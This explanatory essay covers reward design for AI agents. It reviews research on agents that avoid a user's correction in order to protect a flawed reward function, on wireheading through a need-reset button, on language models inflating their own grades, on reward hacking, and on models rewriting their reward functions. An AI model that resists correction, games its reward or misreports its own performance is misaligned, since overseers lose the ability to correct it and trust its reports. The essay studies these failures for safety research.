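The simplest protection against learned weights is a minimum weight. If the weight on heat cannot fall below 0.5, a heat penalty of 8 never counts for less than 4. However, the configurator could still make heat matter little by raising another weight. If the weight on a task worth 5 rises from 1 to 10, the task becomes worth 50, which far outweighs a heat penalty of 4. The weights need upper limits too, or the rule has to be a strict constraint. Strict limits don't protect against a misleading input, and they make the agent less adaptable, because a rescue robot may have good reason to accept a burn.

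If learning cannot change a sensor, the sensor's readings keep their meaning. A thermometer wired directly to the cost module would report 60 °C as 60 °C however much the encoder changed. The world model would still have to predict the sensor's future readings, but the actual readings would correct its mistakes. This would work well for heat, force and battery charge, but not for empathy, because no simple sensor detects that a person is unhappy. The agent could also fool the thermometer by holding ice against it. Engineers could shield or encrypt the whole reward process, but Everitt and colleagues (2019) do not expect this to keep working, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

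Supervised revision can deal with inputs that have to be learned. Whenever engineers update the encoder, they could also change the rule that reads it to keep the rule's meaning stable, so that a person within reach still lowers the reward by 9. The alternative is to freeze the encoder. Everitt and colleagues (2019) show that an agent with a fixed reward function may have a reason to do this itself, because further learning could change what it pursues later. Freezing the encoder would preserve the agent's goals but prevent it from improving its understanding of the world.

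One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that immutability is only very slow learning, since engineers change the "immutable" module between versions of a product. The commenter suggested that the agent's most abstract representations should also change slowly enough for people and safety tools to keep up, perhaps staying much the same for five years at a time. This describes engineering well, but it also matters who makes the changes. If the agent slowly revised its own reward function to score better, the function would still collapse eventually. Engineers can revise it more safely because they can judge a new version by its effects on people, provided they notice when something has gone wrong.

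A realistic agent is hard to correct because it protects its reward function even when the function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with an agent that moves around a simple grid. People want it to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also reach squares that change its rewards directly. The table shows what their analysis predicts an ideal agent of each type would do.

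| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both rewarding, and collects both |
| Uses its present function and foresees the effect of changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores future changes to it | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what is wanted | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

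The last two agents have rewards that people can revise. One ignores future changes to its reward function, which is simpler, but it also does not protect the function from accidents. The other looks for evidence of what people want, so it can prepare for corrections. However, it might interrogate people aggressively to get that evidence, or dismiss a correct update because its designer gave it a poor model of how people express their wishes.

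The best remedy depends on what the designer wants to protect. Direct sensors and limited weights suit the few quantities that an instrument can measure, and LeCun's fixed rule makes the most sense for these. Goals such as empathy depend on learned concepts, and fixing a rule for them would make its mistakes permanent, so people need to be able to revise it. No single remedy covers every route, and every remedy requires someone to check what the agent does.

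### Where the comparison with people fails

The skull makes a person's reward system harder to alter than a robot's would be in a file system. People can influence theirs through thoughts, drugs and training, but they cannot set the weight on pain to zero with one command or copy that change to thousands of other people. Human biology limits placebo relief and reappraisal, whereas an engineer would have to add such limits to software.

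Pain and hunger also protect the body that feels them, whereas LeCun's guardrails are meant to protect other people. Somebody who learns to ignore a burn is likely to be injured, and the injury is evidence of the mistake. If a robot's encoder stops recognising a bystander's distress, the bystander suffers but the robot's cost stays low, so the robot has no error to learn from.

Another problem with LeCun's comparison with parental instincts is that nobody knows how to write those instincts as code. Byrnes accepts that kind people are evidence that a brain-like agent could be kind. But he points out that human kindness might also depend on growing up with a human body in a human community, which engineers could not easily reproduce. Hunger, pain and curiosity are not enough to make a person kind, since people without the usual social instincts do not reliably become kind when others treat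 them kindly.

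## Experiments on agents that can satisfy a fixed reward by a shortcut

LeCun's cost module penalizes an agent for the state it is in. A designer could instead reward the agent for relieving a need, as the rule for salt does in rats, and stop the reward once the need is gone. This seems safer than an open-ended reward, because an agent with no needs left to relieve has little reason to do anything extreme. Two papers from November 2026 tested what happens when such an agent has a button that makes its needs disappear.

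### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give the standard definition of homeostatic reward. Each bodily quantity, such as temperature or glucose, has an ideal value called a set point. The drive measures how far the body is from all its set points together, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

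r_t = V(h_t) − V(h_{t+1})

Here h_t is the list of needs at time t, and V(h) is the drive. If the drive rises, the reward is negative.

Suppose an agent has four needs, each starting at 0.5, and the drive is the unweighted sum of their squares, V(h) = Σ hₖ². The drive starts at 4 × 0.25 = 1. A meal that removes hunger lowers the drive to 0.75 and earns a reward of 0.25. Squaring makes large needs count for more, so a meal that reduces hunger by the same amount, but from 0.8 to 0.3, earns 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55.

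When the rewards over an episode are added up, every drive between the first and the last cancels out, leaving a total of V(h₀) − V(h_T), where T is the final step. The drive cannot fall below 0, so the total cannot exceed 1. An agent that eats, gets hungry and eats again gains nothing overall, because the reward it loses as its hunger grows equals the reward it gets from the next meal. But an action that resets all four needs to zero takes the drive from 1 to 0 and earns the maximum total in one step.

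Most learning agents count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number such as 0.99. The total then becomes

V(h₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ V(h_t) − γᵀ⁻¹ V(h_T)

with the sum running from t = 1 to T − 1. Neither subtracted term can be negative, so the ceiling still holds. The formula also shows why Keramati and Gutkin could prove that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable: the agent can raise the total only by lowering its later drives. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the middle term vanishes. An agent that starved for days and ate at the last moment would then score as well as one that ate at once.

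In the original theory, needs don't change while the agent does nothing, so it has to reach its set points only once. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the needs drift, so the agent has to keep looking after itself. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) proposes this kind of reward for autonomous robots, and *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) builds AI safety tests around it.

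### A button that empties every need

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether the ceiling stops an agent from exploiting the reward. The experiments used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The task reward was almost 1 for finishing quickly and 0 for not finishing.

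The agents also had three needs, which they relieved by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5, so the maximum reward from needs was 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The needs grew at every step, taking 160 steps to go from 0 to 1 at the slower rate and 40 at the faster rate.

One of the seven actions normally did nothing, but in half of the comparison Metoyer made it a reset button that set all three needs to zero. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting, with different random starts, using PPO, a widely used trial-and-error learning method. "Normalization" in the table is a common adjustment that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

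| DoorKey setting | Solved without the button | Solved with the button | Share of steps on the button, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow needs, normalization on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| Slow needs, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| Fast needs, normalization on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| Fast needs, normalization off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents solved the task when the button was absent, and none did when it was present. The ceiling on reward therefore did not ensure that agents still solved the task.

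The button also made the need-based reward worse than no need-based reward. With normalization on, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey from the task reward alone. Adding slowly growing needs raised the number to 20, but adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

### Failure without an incentive to fail

An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75, however it uses the button. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and, for every layout, found a route that finished the task and earned more than 0.75. In the best routes tested that used the button, the agent pressed it once or twice, then went to the goal, and earned at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7, so they did badly by their own reward function.

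This makes the result different from most wireheading arguments, in which the shortcut does yield the most reward. Everitt and colleagues' proofs about self-modification concern agents that already choose the best action, and the agents here never learned to do that. They also didn't press the button compulsively. Agents with slow needs pressed it on fewer than 14.3% of steps, the rate expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

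Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random hits the button every few steps, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. The goal reward is rare, so the frequent small rewards for relief may mask its effect on learning. This fits the behaviour of the trained agents, which still acted almost at random and collected 93 to 96% of the ceiling.

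A large enough penalty for each button press solved the problem. With slow needs and normalization on, only 3 of 20 agents solved DoorKey at a penalty of 0.01, but all 20 solved it at penalties of 0.1 and 1. At 0.1 they learned more slowly than agents without a button. In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent would stop pressing once the penalty passed 0.0114, so the penalties that worked were well above the level needed to remove the incentive to press.

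### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down the predictions before each round of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 failed. With the charge of 0.1, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep pressing and only 3 to solve the task, but 7 kept pressing and all 20 solved it. Metoyer also expected many agents to partly learn the task before the button drew them away, but only 7 of the 77 agents that had reached the goal and later failed showed this pattern. "Never learned" therefore describes the failure better than "gave up". The prediction that normalization would increase repeated pressing also failed, because every agent with a button passed the threshold of five presses per episode.

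Five of the failed predictions concerned "farming", in which an agent without a button keeps dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalization on, farming in DoorKey became common as needs grew faster, reaching 18 of 20 agents at one rate, even though it reduced their total reward. A formula meant to predict farming from growth, discounting and the size of the need reward did not work. Starting agents near the goal did not prevent farming, which is evidence against the idea that they farmed because they had not yet found the goal. Larger need rewards were predicted to increase farming but did not, and turning normalization off removed it at every reward size. Lasting farming never appeared in KeyCorridor. A version that rewarded each event only once was expected to show no farming, but all ten of its agents were classified as farmers, apparently because the measure included aimless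 repetition. The ninth failed prediction was that agents would learn faster with needs that refill.

The code that detected events also had a flaw that made it miss door openings during the first episode in each training environment. Nobody knows how much this affected the results, but the second paper corrected the flaw and found a similar collapse.

### Rewards found by automated search

A hand-designed reward might fail because its designer chose badly, so *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used a computer search to look for a better one. Each candidate reward was based on four needs. The first was relieved by a new view, the second by picking something up, the third by dropping it, and the fourth by opening or closing a door or opening a box. The search set three numbers for each need, twelve in all: how much the need counted, how much an event relieved it, and how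 fast it grew back.

One method drew 120 candidates at random. The other, CMA-ES, also tried 120 but concentrated each new batch near the candidates that had done well. Both methods scored candidates by how well agents learned DoorKey and a second task, UnlockPickup. Metoyer then tested the best candidates on a harder version of KeyCorridor, which was not used in the search.

The score was an agent's average success rate over all of training, from 0 to 1. On the new task, agents scored 0.457 with the CMA-ES reward, 0.298 with the random-search reward and 0.004 with the task reward alone. Even with the CMA-ES reward, agents solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. With the hand-designed reward from the first paper, they scored 0.768 and solved it in all 20, but Metoyer had specified which key and door events mattered for this task.

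The weights in the CMA-ES reward added up to about 2.56, so with every need at 0.5 the ceiling was 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with a free reset button, which had not existed during the search. Their score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents with only the task reward had scored 0.286, although that comparison used different random starts. The agents pressed the button on 10.3% of steps over all of training and 7.9% near the end, again less than chance.

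The average reward from needs was 0.637 per episode with the button and 0.592 without it, so agents gained only 0.045 while losing most of their success at the task.

The collapse was one of Metoyer's registered predictions. The failed predictions were that the CMA-ES reward would beat the random-search reward on each of the two training tasks. The random-search reward scored slightly higher on DoorKey, and the difference on UnlockPickup was too uncertain to show which was better. Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur in its training worlds.

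Animals may have a similar weakness. Keramati and Gutkin argue that saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, appeals to animals because they overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. Sweet things without calories were presumably rare while the taste for sugar evolved, so there was little evolutionary pressure to distinguish them from sugar.

### Agents that infer their own pain

The reset button changes needs that the agent can read directly. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built agents that have to infer one of the inputs to their reward, which they call pain. Each agent lived in a 7 × 7 grid with one square of food, and its reward was

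well-being = w₁ × Objective + w₂ × Expect + w₃ × Compare − w₄ × Pain

The paper defines happiness using three terms. Objective is 1 on the food square and 0 elsewhere, Expect compares an outcome with what the agent expected, and Compare measures the outcome against a fixed standard. Pain is the probability that the agent is in a hidden "pain" state. The agent updates this probability using its observations, which are "noxious" when happiness is negative and "harmless" otherwise.

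In the model of normal pain, noxious observations occur 80% of the time in the pain state and 10% of the time outside it. If the agent starts with a pain probability of 0.22, one noxious observation raises it to

(0.22 × 0.8) / (0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

and a harmless observation would lower it to about 0.06. The pain state also tends to end quickly, with a 70% chance of recovery at each step.

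In the chronic model, the chance of recovery is only 20%, and the chance of a noxious observation is 60% whether or not the agent is in pain, so observations carry no information about whether it is. The probability of pain starts at about 0.78 and stays there, because 0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.7 ≈ 0.78. The agent's "chronic pain" is therefore in effect a constant penalty that its actions cannot change.

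The table shows how many steps the best agents spent on the food. They lived for 2,500 steps when the food stayed in one place, and for 5,000 when it moved every 1,250 steps.

| Parts of happiness available | Food | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and Expect | Stays | 1,973 | 2,296 | 2,295 |
| Objective and Expect | Moves | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| All three | Stays | 2,291 | 2,311 | 2,301 |
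| All three | Moves | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Pain helped a great deal when happiness lacked the Compare term and very little when happiness included it. This makes sense because Compare also subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. A constant penalty probably helps by making actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, which encourages it to explore. The figures come from the best settings in a search over more than 300,000 reward functions for each world. Among the settings tried with Objective and Expect, the worst performers also had chronic pain.

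The best chronic-pain agent in the second row had negative well-being except when it stood on the food, where well-being rose to about zero. Petrowski and Gašić compare this to a person with an addiction who takes a drug for relief. The simulation models how a persistent penalty can drive a search for relief, but it does not show that the agent felt anything. The agent's pain is a probability calculated from low reward and involves no injury or nociception. Petrowski and Gašić also state that the two models do not represent clinical pain.

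The negative total is not evidence of suffering either. With a pain weight of 0.5, the agent loses about 0.39 at every step whatever it does, so the penalty does not change which behaviour is best. A designer could add 0.39 to every reward, and the total would no longer look like a sign of suffering even though the behaviour was the same.

### How far small worlds bear on larger systems

Metoyer's agents started with no knowledge, could press a button without penalty at every step, and learned by one method with almost unchanged settings. One clear failure is enough to show that a ceiling on reward does not by itself protect a task, but the results do not show how often a larger system would fail. A system that already knew how to use keys and doors would reach the goal more often, so relief might not outweigh the task reward. The same researcher ran both studies, and other groups have not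 yet repeated them.

Language models provide some evidence at a larger scale. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. When the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward, it inflated its grades less but was still overconfident. The shortcut was the best strategy because a model could give itself full marks every time. The reward was capped for each answer, but the total was not.

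Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in text versions of small grid worlds (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026). In a tomato-watering task where an agent can gain reward by changing what it observes, GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened such gaps. The instructions did not explain the tasks, so some of the poor scores may reflect confusion. In a boat-racing task, telling one model the goal raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, but another model scored 48 without being told.

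*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that language models sometimes start maximizing a quantity they are supposed to keep near a set level, even when no shortcut is available.

Direct tampering looks much rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models that had practised on increasingly exploitable tasks then rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of cases. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour, but the practice tasks were artificial. Exploiting a flawed reward is more common, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers' reports describe it in recent frontier models. The grid worlds are therefore most useful for finding ways a design can fail, which engineers then have to look for in the systems they build.

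### Compared with human pain relief

Pressing the reset button changes the needs that the rule V(h) takes as input but leaves the rule itself the same, much as descending control can weaken a pain signal before it reaches the brain. An ideal agent would press the button once and then continue with the task, as many people do after taking a painkiller.

However, the button is far stronger than anything people can learn to do. It removes every need at once, whereas a placebo cream lowered heat pain by about 30% and would do nothing for hunger. Some kinds of bodily relief also fade if the need isn't met. A hungry mouse's hunger signal falls when it smells chocolate but returns if no calories follow, while the simulated needs start again from zero after every press. Self-produced pleasure such as jhana takes long practice, which may act as a penalty, although nobody can say whether it corresponds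 to a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1.

Unmet needs cannot injure a simulated agent either. Its hunger is only a number, so it can set that number to zero without eating and not starve.

People also usually learn to feed themselves and avoid injury long before they learn to meditate or take painkillers. Metoyer's agents had the button from the start of training. Researchers could make the comparison closer by training agents until they reliably solve DoorKey before giving them the button. If the agents kept solving DoorKey, easy relief would be dangerous mainly during early learning.
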